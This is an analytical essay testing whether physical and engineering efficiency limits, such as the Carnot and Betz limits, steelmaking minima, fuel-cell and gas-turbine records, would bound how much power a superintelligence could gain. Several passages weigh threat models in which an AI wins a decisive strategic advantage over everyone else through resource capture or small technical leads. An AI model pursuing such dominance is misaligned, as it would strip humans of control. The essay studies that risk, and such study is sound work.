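# Whether engineering efficiency limits bound the power a superintelligence could gain

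## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An engineering efficiency limit is the most useful output a machine can get from a given input. Physics sets some of these limits and practical engineering sets others. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 per cent of the electricity they use into motion, so no future motor can be much more efficient. Some people infer from such examples that if the technologies civilisation runs on are close to their limits, even an AI far more capable than any human would find little left to improve, and its intelligence would bring it only modest power.

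Many worries about advanced AI start from the possibility that one system, or whoever controls it, could come to dominate everyone else. A physical limit on power might rule that out even without laws or safety research. But inferring such a limit from engineering efficiency requires reasoning from thermodynamics through economics to politics, and some terms change meaning along the way.

### Superintelligence, power and decisive advantage

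A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this standard with a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

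That definition does not require factories, money or soldiers. Power, by contrast, is the ability to bring about outcomes against the resistance of others, including control of resources, people and institutions. A tax office has power over a shopkeeper who would rather not pay. Physicists use the same word for energy delivered per second, measured in watts, which has little to do with power over others.

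A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could overcome all opponents together. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a sharper test, under which the holder must have the ability and the political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A weapon that its owner would never use therefore does not count. Pimpale's historical analogue is the United States in the late 1940s, which had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them when the Soviet Union did not. Some American hawks wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths.

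### Efficiency, limits and headroom

Efficiency is useful output divided by the input needed to get it. A motor that draws 100 joules of electricity and delivers 90 joules of motion is 90 per cent efficient.

The theoretical limit is the best efficiency that physical law allows for a stated method under stated conditions. The classic case is the heat engine, a machine that turns heat into motion, such as a petrol engine or the turbine in a coal-fired power station. Its efficiency cannot exceed

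(T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

where T_hot is the temperature of the hot part and T_cold that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). With the hot part at 1,500 K and the surroundings at about 300 K, the ceiling is 1,200 / 1,500, or 80 per cent.

The words "for a stated method" matter because a method can be at its efficiency limit while the task it performs is still far from its own. An ordinary electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, so it is 100 per cent efficient and cannot be improved. A heat pump does the same job by moving heat in from outdoors, and it can deliver several joules of heat for each joule of electricity.

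The practical limit is the best efficiency one can expect after allowing for materials, speed, cost and reliability. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015), in its work on energy use in iron and steelmaking, separates four levels of consumption:

- current typical: what plants actually used in 2010;
- state of the art: what they might use with the best technology already available anywhere;
- practical minimum: what they might use with technologies now under development;
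- thermodynamic minimum: the least that ideal conditions allow, which commercial plants typically cannot reach.

The thermodynamic minimum will not change, but the practical minimum depends on what engineers are working on. A superintelligence might develop something that nobody has started on, so it could lower the practical minimum without breaking any law of physics.

Where one draws the boundary of the machine also matters. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* distinguishes conversion devices, such as a boiler, from passive systems, such as the house it warms. Better insulation cuts the fuel bill even if the boiler is already as efficient as a boiler can be.

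Headroom is the factor by which performance could still improve before reaching a stated limit. A power station that is 40 per cent efficient, with a limit of 80 per cent, has a headroom of two. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a lamp that gives ten times as much light per watt as its predecessor is one order of magnitude more efficient.

Estimates of headroom vary widely between technologies. Electric motors could improve by a factor of only about 1.1. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the possible gain from better AI software at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. It estimates that chips could add roughly another six orders of magnitude if they approach the Landauer limit (the least heat released when one bit of information is erased). These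 estimates are much less certain than the motor figure, which anyone can check with a meter. Still, a general claim that "technology is near its limits" has to cover AI software and chips as well as motors.

### An argument about economic growth

The efficiency argument comes from people who were asking whether the economy can keep growing. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, the physicist Murphy (2011) noted that the world economy had grown by about 5 per cent a year since 1950, faster than energy use. Efficiency gains explained part of the difference, and he asked how long they could continue. Refrigerators and family cars had doubled their efficiency in roughly 35 years, or 2 per cent a year, while airliners were hardly more efficient than the Boeing 747 of 1970. He took 1 per cent a year as a loose average for society as a whole.

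Murphy then estimated how far efficiency could rise. Heat engines consumed about two-thirds of the energy used in the United States. Power stations ran at 30 to 40 per cent efficiency and cars at 15 to 25 per cent, and the formula above, together with the usual engineering losses, left little room to double those figures. Large gains elsewhere would not help much. Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its energy on direct heating. Replacing every furnace with a perfect heat pump would cut that to 1 per cent, a tenfold improvement in heating that saves only 9 per cent of the country's energy. Murphy expected society's overall efficiency to rise by about a factor of two before reaching its limits, though he allowed that others might prefer three or four. At 1 per cent a year, efficiency would double in about 70 years.

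The factor of two is Murphy's judgement of what engineers can build, not a physical limit. A car engine that is 20 per cent efficient, with a ceiling of 80 per cent, could in theory improve fourfold. The calculation also may not cover a machine that works by a different method. By Murphy's own reckoning, an electric drive train at 70 per cent is 3.5 times as efficient as a petrol engine at 20 per cent, though most of that gain vanishes if the electricity comes from a fossil-fuel station (0.40 for the station × 0.90 for the grid × 0.70 for the car gives about 25 per cent). He argues that even with entirely new energy sources, waste heat would eventually limit growth in energy use on Earth. Eleven years later, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), he held the same view and expected "much less than an order of magnitude" of further improvement in most applications.

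In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Magnus Vinding used efficiency limits to argue against forecasts that growth will soon become many times faster. One of his five reasons is that many technologies "cannot get orders of magnitude more efficient". Electric pumps and motors are already around 90 per cent efficient, and the best solar panels are above 40 per cent, so the panels can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. Vinding also thought that the rapid growth in computing power behind the largest AI training runs had stopped after 2018, but Genewein and colleagues report growth of about fourfold a year over the past decade. His efficiency argument does not depend on that claim, and his figures for motors and panels are hard to dispute.

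A more recent version of the claim, in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), is that AI cannot set off explosive growth because thermodynamic constraints are tightening fast. The paper argues that efficiency gains won't help, because they make energy cheaper to use, so people use more of it and total consumption rises.

In these pieces, Murphy and Vinding were asking how large the world's total output can become and how fast. Neither set out to show how much power a single AI could gain over other people. Applying their point to that question takes a further step, because the same efficiency gain can matter more in a contest than it does for long-run growth. Getting twice the output from the same inputs would sustain 5 per cent annual growth for only about fourteen years, but it would give a firm or an army an enormous advantage over an otherwise equal rival.

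### The argument as premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Key technologies are near their limits.
2. No intelligence can pass a physical limit.
3. Gaining power depends on surpassing present efficiency.
4. So a superintelligence's power cannot rise far above present levels.

Premise 2 is true by definition, provided the limit is real. If a machine exceeded it, either the limit was not physical or it applied to some other method. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence accept this too. Genewein and colleagues call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits it would face, from the speed of light to the time many experiments take. They add that the list does not make it easy to tell whether any concrete feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. We can therefore accept premise 2 and still know very little about what a superintelligence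 could do, so the dispute is over premises 1 and 3.

Whether premise 1 is true depends partly on measurement and partly on what "key" and "near" mean. Motors are near their limits by any standard. It is much less clear whether computers, or the software that runs on them, are near theirs, and an AI would presumably want to improve those first. "Near" also has to specify which limit is meant, since an industrial plant can be close to its practical limit and still use several times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

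Premise 3, which moves the argument from machines to people, can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, better efficiency is one thing that helps an agent gain power. This is surely true, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because an agent could also gain power in other ways. The conclusion needs the strong reading, on which an agent cannot gain much power without machines far more efficient than today's. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, arguing that groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, so an AI strongly superior in only one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage.

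Pimpale reports the criticism that intelligence alone may not produce a war-winning weapon, because building one can also take large amounts of energy, physical experiments and time. These constraints are real, but they don't show that efficiency limits bound an agent's power. They limit what resources an agent can acquire and how quickly, and they would apply equally if every motor and turbine were far from its efficiency limit.

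### Output as a product of three factors

The difference between using resources well and having a lot of them can be written as an identity:

**total useful output = resources captured × efficiency of conversion × value obtained from each unit of output**

A device that is 50 per cent efficient delivers 50 units of energy from an input of 100. Perfecting the device would raise its output to 100, so with fixed input, any intelligence could at most double the output. Feeding the original device 1,000 units would yield 500, ten times its original output and five times what the perfect device delivers from 100. Similarly, no one can make a 40 per cent efficient solar panel ten times as efficient, but ten times the area of the same panels under the same sun gives ten times the electricity.

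The identity implies that a ceiling on efficiency caps total output only if something also caps the other two factors. Because it holds by definition, it cannot show how hard it is to find the extra 900 units. Economic growth figures have the same structure, because when quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates roughly add. Murphy puts the recent growth of the world economy at about 3 per cent a year, with 2 per cent from using more energy and 1 per cent from getting more economic value out of each unit of it. The 1 per cent reflects both the efficiency of machines and the value people place on what the machines deliver.

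Value per unit is the least physical of the three factors. A kilowatt-hour that runs a computer can do far more useful work with a good program than with a bad one, even on the same chip. Murphy doubts that this factor can grow forever. If energy and materials stop growing when they make up half of the economy, and the economy still expands tenfold each century, their share falls to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would by then cost next to nothing. He finds this absurd, because people cannot do without those things, and one person could afford to buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy means this as an objection to endless growth, but the buyer in his example would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else without making any machine more efficient.

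## What physical theory rules out, and under which assumptions

The efficiency argument's second premise is that no intelligence can pass a physical limit. That is true of limits that follow only from laws with no known exceptions. But engineers also use the word "limit" for results that follow from those laws plus a description of one kind of machine, and these don't apply to other kinds. To tell the two apart, one has to go through the derivation and see where each assumption enters.

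### Heat engines

Heat engines produce most of the world's electricity. Their efficiency is limited because heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Physicists state this precisely using a quantity called entropy. A body at temperature T loses Q/T of entropy when it gives up heat Q, and gains Q/T when it absorbs the same amount. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls.

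Suppose an engine takes 1,900 joules of heat from a furnace at 1,900 K. The furnace loses 1,900/1,900 = 1 joule per kelvin of entropy. The engine ends each cycle as it began, so its entropy stays the same. The surroundings therefore have to gain at least 1 joule per kelvin, which at 300 K takes 300 joules of heat. At most 1,600 joules, or 84 per cent, remain to do work. The same steps with any two temperatures give the heat-engine formula from the previous section, which simplifies to 1 − T_cold/T_hot. Physicists call this limit the Carnot efficiency, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot.

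The derivation of Carnot's efficiency limit does not depend on steam, pistons or turbine blades, so a better working fluid cannot raise the limit. Nor does it depend on Carnot's own theory of heat, which physicists later abandoned while keeping the limit. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (Ouerdane, Apertet and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid that drives an engine the way falling water drives a mill wheel.

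An engine can reach 84 per cent only if it runs infinitely slowly. Heat crosses a wall only when one side is hotter than the other, and every such temperature gap creates extra entropy. An engine with no gaps avoids this loss, but it draws no heat and so delivers no energy per second.

In a simple model of an engine running at a useful speed, heat passes from the furnace to the engine's working fluid through a wall that carries 1 kilowatt for each kelvin of temperature difference, and everything after the wall is perfect. The only choice left is how hot to keep the fluid.

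| Temperature of the fluid | Heat drawn | Efficiency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 K | 0 kW | 84% | 0 kW |
| 1,400 K | 500 kW | 79% | 393 kW |
| 1,000 K | 900 kW | 70% | 630 kW |
| 755 K | 1,145 kW | 60% | 690 kW |
| 500 K | 1,400 kW | 40% | 560 kW |
| 300 K | 1,600 kW | 0% | 0 kW |

Output peaks at 755 K, the square root of 1,900 × 300, where the efficiency is 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), or about 60 per cent. This is called the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency after Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, who published the same formula in 1975 for an engine with a wall on the cold side as well. *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* (Johal and Jayannavar, 2019) traces it back to a 1929 model. The Soviet scientist Ivan Novikov, who worked on it in the 1950s, had a practical reason to care about maximum output. A nuclear station is expensive to build but cheap to fuel, so its electricity is cheapest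 when it produces as much as it can.

The same 60 per cent efficiency also appears in a model where the engine runs infinitely slowly. The Carnot formula assumes that the furnace stays at 1,900 K however much heat the engine takes. Johal and Jayannavar replace the furnace with a finite hot body that cools as the engine runs, and use a cold body of the same size that warms up. Even a perfect engine then has to stop when both bodies reach 755 K, having turned 60 per cent of the heat it drew into work. Hot gas from a burner behaves more like this cooling body than like a furnace at constant temperature.

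The Curzon–Ahlborn figure holds only under particular assumptions, although many researchers came to treat it as the upper bound for any real engine at maximum output. Johal and Jayannavar note that the formula changes if heat crosses the wall by a different law. Esposito, Kawai and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines*, made the weaker assumption that the entropy wasted in each cycle is inversely proportional to the cycle's length. They found that efficiency at maximum output can then lie anywhere from η/2 to η/(2 − η), where η is the Carnot efficiency. For 1,900 K and 300 K, that range runs from 42 to 73 per cent. Efficiency is highest when nearly all the waste occurs on the hot side, and it equals the Curzon–Ahlborn value when the waste is equal on both sides. Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues (2016), in *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn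 efficiency*, likewise conclude that the value belongs to one particular class of engines.

An engine also doesn't have to run at maximum output. *Maximum Efficiency of Low-Dissipation Heat Engines at Arbitrary Power* (2016) argues for running slightly below it, because a small loss of output brings a large gain in efficiency. In the table, moving from 755 K to 1,000 K reduces output by 9 per cent and raises efficiency from 60 to 70 per cent. With a wall that carried twice as much heat per kelvin, the engine could deliver the same 690 kilowatts at 80 per cent efficiency. Practical limits therefore lie below the Carnot ceiling, but how far below depends on the price of fuel, the price of equipment and the quality of the heat exchangers.

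### Wind turbines

A wind turbine can extract only part of the wind's energy because the air has to keep moving. If the rotor took all the energy out of the air, the air would stop behind it and block the air that followed. If the rotor barely slowed the air, it would collect hardly any energy. The German physicist Albert Betz published the best compromise between these extremes in 1919.

Let the air leave at a fraction a of the speed at which it arrived. The force on the rotor equals the momentum that the air loses each second, and the work done by that force must equal the kinetic energy lost. Both conditions hold only if the air crosses the rotor at the average of its arriving and leaving speeds. Compared with undisturbed wind, a share (1 + a)/2 of the air therefore gets through the rotor. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so this air gives up a share 1 − a² of its energy.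 The turbine captures the product of the two:

(1 + a)/2 × (1 − a²)

If the air stops completely (a = 0), the formula gives 50 per cent, though a real flow could not continue if the air stopped. If the air leaves at half its original speed, the formula gives 56 per cent. The maximum is at a = 1/3, when the air leaves at a third of its original speed. Two-thirds of the air then passes through and gives up eight-ninths of its energy, for a total of 16/27, or 59.3 per cent.

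The derivation treats the rotor as a single thin disc, with air of constant density flowing straight through it at the same speed everywhere. A second rotor behind the first, which the derivation excludes, could draw energy from air that is still moving at a third of its original speed. A more general theory, which lets the speed vary along the way, puts the ceiling at two-thirds, only 12 per cent above the Betz limit. Friction and swirling air have so far kept real machines with several rotors from achieving that gain. Inventors sometimes claim to have beaten Betz with a funnel that directs extra wind onto the blades, but they usually count only the rotor's area and not the funnel's.

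Betz's limit therefore has exceptions, but designs that exceed it gain little. The limit also applies only to the wind that blows through a given area. Blades twice as long sweep four times the area and can collect four times the energy at the same efficiency.

### Iron from ore and from scrap

Making iron requires removing the oxygen from iron ore, which is largely iron oxide. At constant temperature and pressure, the least work this can take is the change in a quantity called the Gibbs energy, which is also the most work the reverse reaction can deliver. If a process could remove the oxygen with less work, it could be paired with an ideal device that extracts work from turning the iron back into oxide. Together they would turn heat from the surroundings into work indefinitely, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

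According to standard tables, splitting one mole of the oxide Fe2O3 into iron and oxygen at room temperature takes at least about 742 kilojoules of work. A mole contains 111.7 grams of iron, so the minimum is about 6,640 kilojoules per kilogram of iron, or 6.6 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne.

The minimum is higher for liquid metal, which is what steelmakers want. Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, calculated a minimum of 8.62 GJ per tonne for liquid steel from pure ore. Heating and melting the iron takes 1.27 GJ of this, and removing the oxygen takes the other 7.35 GJ. The 7.35 GJ is higher than the 6.6 GJ from the Gibbs calculation because it includes all the energy that goes into the reaction, while the Gibbs figure includes only the part that must be supplied as work. The difference, about a tenth of the total,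 can come from the surroundings as heat.

Fruehan and colleagues then added the features of a real blast furnace one at a time. The furnace runs on coke, a fuel made from coal, and the iron that comes out contains about 5 per cent carbon, which raises the minimum to 9.8 GJ per tonne. Rock in the ore raises it to 10.2 GJ. Ash from the fuel and small amounts of silicon and manganese in the metal raise it to 10.4 GJ, which they take as the practical minimum. Actual blast furnaces in 2000 used 13 to 14 GJ, only about 1.3 times that minimum.

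Some of the energy used in steelmaking goes into steps that the product does not strictly need. Making coke and baking fine ore into lumps together use about 5 GJ per tonne of steel, and in theory a plant could do without both. Hot rolling, which presses a slab into sheet, takes at least 0.85 GJ per tonne if the slab starts cold, but only 0.025 GJ of that changes the shape of the steel, and the rest reheats the slab. A plant that rolls the slab while it is still hot from casting avoids the reheating, which cuts the minimum to about a thirtieth.

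A published theoretical minimum can mislead a reader who does not check which inputs it assumes. Fruehan and colleagues give 7.9 GJ per tonne for steel made from blast-furnace iron, less than the 8.62 GJ for steel made from pure ore. The first figure is lower because more than a fifth of the metal is scrap, which steelmakers melt with the heat released by converting the iron to steel.

### Changing the method

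Melting pure scrap takes 1.27 GJ per tonne, about a seventh of the minimum for making steel from ore. Dirt in the scrap and air leaking into the furnace raise this to about 1.6 GJ, still far less than any ore-based plant could achieve. Scrap takes less energy because the oxygen in the ore has already been removed. Fruehan and colleagues call the energy used to do this the energy "invested" in scrap, and they point out that scrap supplies are finite, so the world will always need some new iron from ore. Recycling cannot increase the world's total stock of steel, though a single firm or state can increase its own by buying scrap that others would have used.

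A fuel cell generates electricity by a different method from a heat engine, so the Carnot formula does not cap its efficiency. In a solid oxide fuel cell, oxygen from the air picks up electrons on one side of a ceramic layer, crosses the layer as ions and combines with the fuel on the other side. The electrons it leaves there flow back through an outside circuit as current. The second law still limits the electrical output to the Gibbs energy released when the fuel reacts. For methane, that is about 818 of the 890 kilojoules released by burning each mole, or 92 per cent.

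Reverion, a spin-off from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), builds container-sized plants of this kind that run on biogas. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) reports that one of them reached an electrical efficiency of 74.2 per cent at a biogas site in Mühlacker, Germany. It quotes Hartmut Spliethoff, head of TUM's Chair of Energy Systems, as saying that about 65 per cent is still considered the upper limit for thermal power plants. Fuel cells of this type typically run at around 1,000 K. A heat engine running on heat at that temperature could not exceed 70 per cent even in theory, so if the reported figure is right, the plant was more efficient than a perfect heat engine would have been.

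The university's own article, TUM's *More power*, does not confirm the number. It describes an earlier prototype, reports no measured efficiency, and expects 80 per cent only from "future systems". Commercial fuel cell systems burn off some unused fuel, while the Munich design should gain efficiency by circulating the gas in a closed loop, which uses nearly all the methane. A steam turbine can then make more electricity from the waste heat. *Smarter fuel cell systems boost energy efficiency*, a page in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, also gives 80 per cent, but in the company's own description. The 74.2 per cent therefore rests on the company's announcement and the endorsement of a professor whose group developed the technology. That figure is plausible and well below the cell's theoretical ceiling.

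Going from 65 to 74.2 per cent efficiency yields 14 per cent more electricity from the same fuel, which is useful but small compared with the gains the efficiency argument has to rule out. Engineers usually leave the heat of condensing steam out of the fuel's energy content, and on that basis a perfect methane cell would produce about 1.6 times as much electricity as a thermal plant at 65 per cent. The pessimists are therefore right that no method of turning fuel into electricity will bring a tenfold improvement.

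Explosives show how much more can be gained from a new method than from improving an old one. A chemical explosive releases energy when the bonds between its atoms rearrange, and each rearrangement yields at most a few electronvolts (a unit of energy used at the atomic scale). This limits chemical explosives to a few megajoules per kilogram. TNT gives about 4.2, and another century of work by the best chemists could not have multiplied that by ten. Splitting a uranium-235 nucleus releases around 200 million electronvolts. Complete fission of a kilogram yields about 80 million megajoules, roughly twenty million times as much as a kilogram of TNT.

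The first uranium weapon, dropped on Hiroshima, was also very inefficient. Less than one of its roughly 64 kilograms of uranium underwent fission, yet it released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Someone in 1935 could have correctly measured how close explosives were to their chemical limit without foreseeing the weapons of 1945. The United States had its advantage in the late 1940s because it had switched from chemical to nuclear explosives, and even an inefficient nuclear bomb was far more powerful than a perfect chemical one.

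### Three classes of limit

These cases suggest sorting limits by what it would take to get past them. A few laws hold for every method. Energy cannot come from nothing, total entropy cannot fall, and no signal can travel faster than light. A message from London to New York needs at least 18 milliseconds, even if it travels in a straight line through the Earth. In a passage that Ouerdane and colleagues quote, Albert Einstein wrote that classical thermodynamics "will never be overthrown" within the scope of its basic concepts. But these laws permit a great deal. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of any material contains about 1,100 times the energy that fission extracts from a kilogram of uranium, so conservation of energy alone would not rule out a bomb far more powerful than a fission bomb.

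Most of the efficiency limits people cite apply only to a particular method. The Carnot limit of 84 per cent is for heat engines operating between 1,900 K and 300 K, and a furnace at 3,000 K would raise it to 90 per cent if materials could withstand the heat. The Betz limit applies to a single thin rotor, the 9.8 GJ minimum to iron from a blast furnace, and the Landauer limit to erasing a bit. These limits are sound physics, and no amount of intelligence will produce a single-rotor turbine that captures 70 per cent of the wind's energy. But an inventor can avoid such a limit by reaching the same goal in another way.

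The remaining limits are conjectures. Experts believe them because nobody has done better, or because a proof seems to cover more cases than it does. The Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency was one such limit for decades, and so was the belief, held until 2026, that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. Spliethoff's 65 per cent limit for thermal plants is a judgement about materials and costs, and better materials could raise it. These limits are the most vulnerable to a superintelligence, because a better proof or a cleverer design may be enough to remove them.

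A limit for a whole task supports the argument better than a limit for one machine. Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, tried to calculate such limits for the world's energy use. He compared each type of device with the least energy that thermodynamics allows for its job, and found that conversion devices such as engines, burners and refrigerators could in theory use 89 per cent less. That would be about a ninefold improvement in efficiency, compared with the factor of two that Murphy expected in practice. Burners rank high on Cullen's list of potential savings. A burner, like an electric heater, can deliver nearly all its energy as heat and still use several times as much energy as an ideal heat pump would need.

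Cullen argues that theoretical and practical limits stay the same over time, so they cover designs nobody has thought of yet. This is true of the theoretical limits, as long as the task stays the same. The claim is harder to accept for the practical limits, which depend on what engineers have thought of so far. He estimates that passive systems such as houses and cars could save 73 per cent with better insulation and lighter vehicles, but a stronger or lighter material would change that estimate.

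People can sometimes achieve the same goal through a different task, to which a given physical limit doesn't apply. Someone who wants to talk to a colleague abroad can call instead of flying. The minimum energy for moving a 300-tonne aircraft across the Atlantic is still valid, but it doesn't limit the call.

### What theory leaves open

Thermodynamics can establish a limit on how well a given method performs. It does not identify every possible method, so it cannot rule out a better one unless a universal law prevents it. In 1935, physicists had no proof of whether uranium could be used to make a weapon, and they found out by experiment.

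Conversely, a method that breaks no physical law may still be impossible to build at a tolerable cost. William Grove demonstrated a fuel cell around 1840, but for most of the time since then it has been cheaper to burn the fuel. Reverion buys its cells from established manufacturers and says on the CORDIS page that the individual components are all commercially available. The arrangement of the components and the software that controls them are new. A more capable designer might have found that arrangement decades earlier, but might still have lacked cells that were cheap and durable enough.

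Even a working design has to go into production. Pattanaik (2026), in *Reverion raises $175m to scale carbon-negative power plants*, reports that the company raised the money to expand its manufacturing, a year after it announced the record. Thermodynamics can't predict that sum, or whether the plants will ever be cheap enough to displace gas turbines. Both depend on materials, factories and prices. These practical constraints weaken the assumption that a superintelligence would simply invent its way around each efficiency limit. But they also give little support to the argument that efficiency limits would bound its power, because physics doesn't fix today's costs, and an AI that made engineering work cheaper would lower some of them.

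## Measurements of turbines, steelworks and other plant against their limits

Physical theory sets the limits on efficiency, and measurements of working plant show how far below them today's equipment runs. For machines that burn fuel, turn shafts and smelt metal, the gap is usually small, and engineers could seldom double the efficiency of the best model on the market. The gap is much wider for the houses, vehicles and factories that those machines serve. The premise that key technologies are near their limits therefore looks stronger when one measures the machines alone than when one measures the whole house, vehicle or factory.

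### Ten technologies and their limits

The table gives rounded figures. For steel, aluminium and ammonia, the numbers show energy used, so lower is better.

| Technology | Typical | Best | Limit | Factor left from best | Factor left from typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | about 50% | 64.2% | about 76% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Wind turbine, at its best wind speed | 40–45% | about 50% | 59.3% | 1.2 | 1.3–1.5 |
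| Industrial electric motor | 81–96% | 96.8% | about 98% | 1.01 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Pump | 60–75% | about 90% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Silicon solar cell | 23–26% | about 28% | 33% | 1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| LED lamp (lumens per watt) | about 100 | 210 | 284–350 | 1.4–1.7 | 2.8–3.5 |
| Air conditioner (heat removed per unit of electricity) | 5.5–8.5 | 8.5 | 9–11 | 1.1–1.3 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Steel (GJ per tonne) | 21 | about 15 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
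| Aluminium (kWh per kg) | about 14 | about 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Ammonia (GJ per tonne) | 35–40 | 28 | 21 | 1.3 | 1.7–1.9 |

None of the ten technologies here could become more than about twice as efficient as the best existing equipment, and most could improve by less than a factor of 1.4. Vinding's claim that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient is correct for all ten.

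The limits are of different kinds. The wind figure is the Betz limit for a single rotor, and the steel figure is the theoretical minimum for pure ore. Leonardo Paoli and Jonathan Cullen (2019) estimated the limits for motors, LEDs and air conditioners in *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, ignoring cost but allowing for unavoidable friction and imperfect materials. Such estimates can be off by a percentage point or two. For motors of 5 to 20 kilowatts, the best model they found on the market was 96.5 per cent efficient, above their estimated limit of 94.7 to 95.4 per cent.

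Their air-conditioner figures are several years old, and their best LED, from 2015, gave 107 lumens per watt (a lumen measures light as the eye perceives it). The top class of the European Union's energy label now requires at least 210. LEDs thus closed about half of the remaining gap to their limit in roughly a decade, which shows how quickly a young technology can approach its limit.

The solar figure depends most on the choice of method. The engineering association IEEE gives a ceiling of about 33 per cent for a silicon cell with a single junction (the boundary layer where light produces a voltage). Such a cell wastes part of the energy of blue light and cannot absorb deep infrared. Stacking several junctions, each suited to a different band of colours, avoids much of this loss. *Photovoltaic Energy Conversion* (2010) puts the limit for all such designs at about 90 per cent, or 3.5 times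 what a good commercial cell achieves. Multi-junction cells above 40 per cent exist, but they cost too much for ordinary rooftops.

Aluminium smelting has the most room for improvement of the ten. A smelter passes current through a bath of molten salts to pull oxygen away from the metal, and about half of the electricity only heats the bath. Moving the electrodes closer together would waste less electricity, but the liquid aluminium sloshes in the cell's strong magnetic field and would short-circuit a narrower gap. Engineers have worked on this problem for more than a century.

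### Gas turbines

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. The steam turbine generates up to half as much electricity as the gas turbine, without using more fuel. No other type of large thermal power plant is as efficient, and manufacturers compete publicly to set the efficiency record.

| Year | Plant | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Irsching, Germany | 60.75% net |
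| January 2016 | Düsseldorf, Germany | 61.5% |
| June 2016 | Bouchain, France | 62.22% net |
| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya, Japan | 63.08% gross |
| 2024 | Keadby 2, United Kingdom | 64.18% |

The Irsching figure comes from a test run that Siemens described in *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011), and the Düsseldorf figure comes from Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record* (2016). GE (2018) announced the Japanese record and mentioned the earlier French one. Guinness World Records verified Keadby 2's result in May 2024 and still lists the plant in *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*.

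These records are not strictly comparable. Gross efficiency counts all the electricity a plant generates, while net efficiency subtracts what its pumps and fans use. If Nishi-Nagoya used 1.5 per cent of its output on site, its net efficiency would be about 62.1 per cent, slightly below Bouchain's. Modern Power Systems reports that outside companies evaluated the Keadby tests and that the results were corrected to standard weather conditions. In *World's largest, most efficient gas turbine* (2021), Mitsubishi had already claimed more than 64 per cent for its test plant.

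Taken at face value, the record rose by 3.4 percentage points in thirteen years, so the same gas now yields 5.6 per cent more electricity. Siemens spent more than €500 million on the Irsching prototype and had over 750 employees work on it. Pearl Street in New York, the first commercial power station, was about 2.5 per cent efficient in 1882, according to *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency*. The best plants now get 26 times as much electricity from each unit of fuel, so most of the possible improvement has already happened.

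S. C. Gülen, an engineer at the construction company Bechtel, explains what stands in the way of the next point. Gülen, in *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development*, compares real plants with an ideal combined cycle. The ideal plant takes in heat while compressed air warms from the compressor's exit temperature (T2) to the turbine's inlet temperature (T3), and it rejects heat only at the temperature of the outside air (T1). Its efficiency is

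1 − T1 × ln(T3/T2) / (T3 − T2)

For outside air at 15 °C, a turbine inlet at 1,600 °C and air at 22 times atmospheric pressure, the three temperatures are 288, 696 and 1,873 K, and the formula gives 76 per cent. This is lower than the Carnot efficiency of about 85 per cent for the same highest and lowest temperatures, because much of the heat enters before the air is at its hottest.

Designers cannot control the ambient temperature, so they can raise a turbine's ideal efficiency only by raising the inlet temperature and the pressure. Gülen expects the next generation of turbines to run at 1,700 °C. With slightly higher pressure to match, that raises the ideal efficiency by one percentage point. Real plants achieved about 82 per cent of the ideal when he assessed them, so another hundred degrees would add less than one point in practice.

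Hotter gas also has drawbacks. The gas is already hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades, so the compressor blows cooler air through and over the blades to protect them. Compressing that air takes work, and the air cools the gas by about 110 °C before the gas reaches the first rotating blades. Hotter flames also form more nitrogen oxides, which regulators restrict. For steam, Gülen puts the state of the art at 600 °C, and going higher would require more expensive alloys in the boiler and pipes.

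Gülen also breaks down the losses for a gas turbine without the steam stage. A machine that is 41.4 per cent efficient could reach 53.4 per cent if engineers removed every loss except the one in the combustor. The ideal is 58.7 per cent, but burning fuel in a flame unavoidably destroys some of its capacity to do work. Fuel cells have no flame, which is how Reverion could report a higher efficiency for its fuel cells than that of any turbine.

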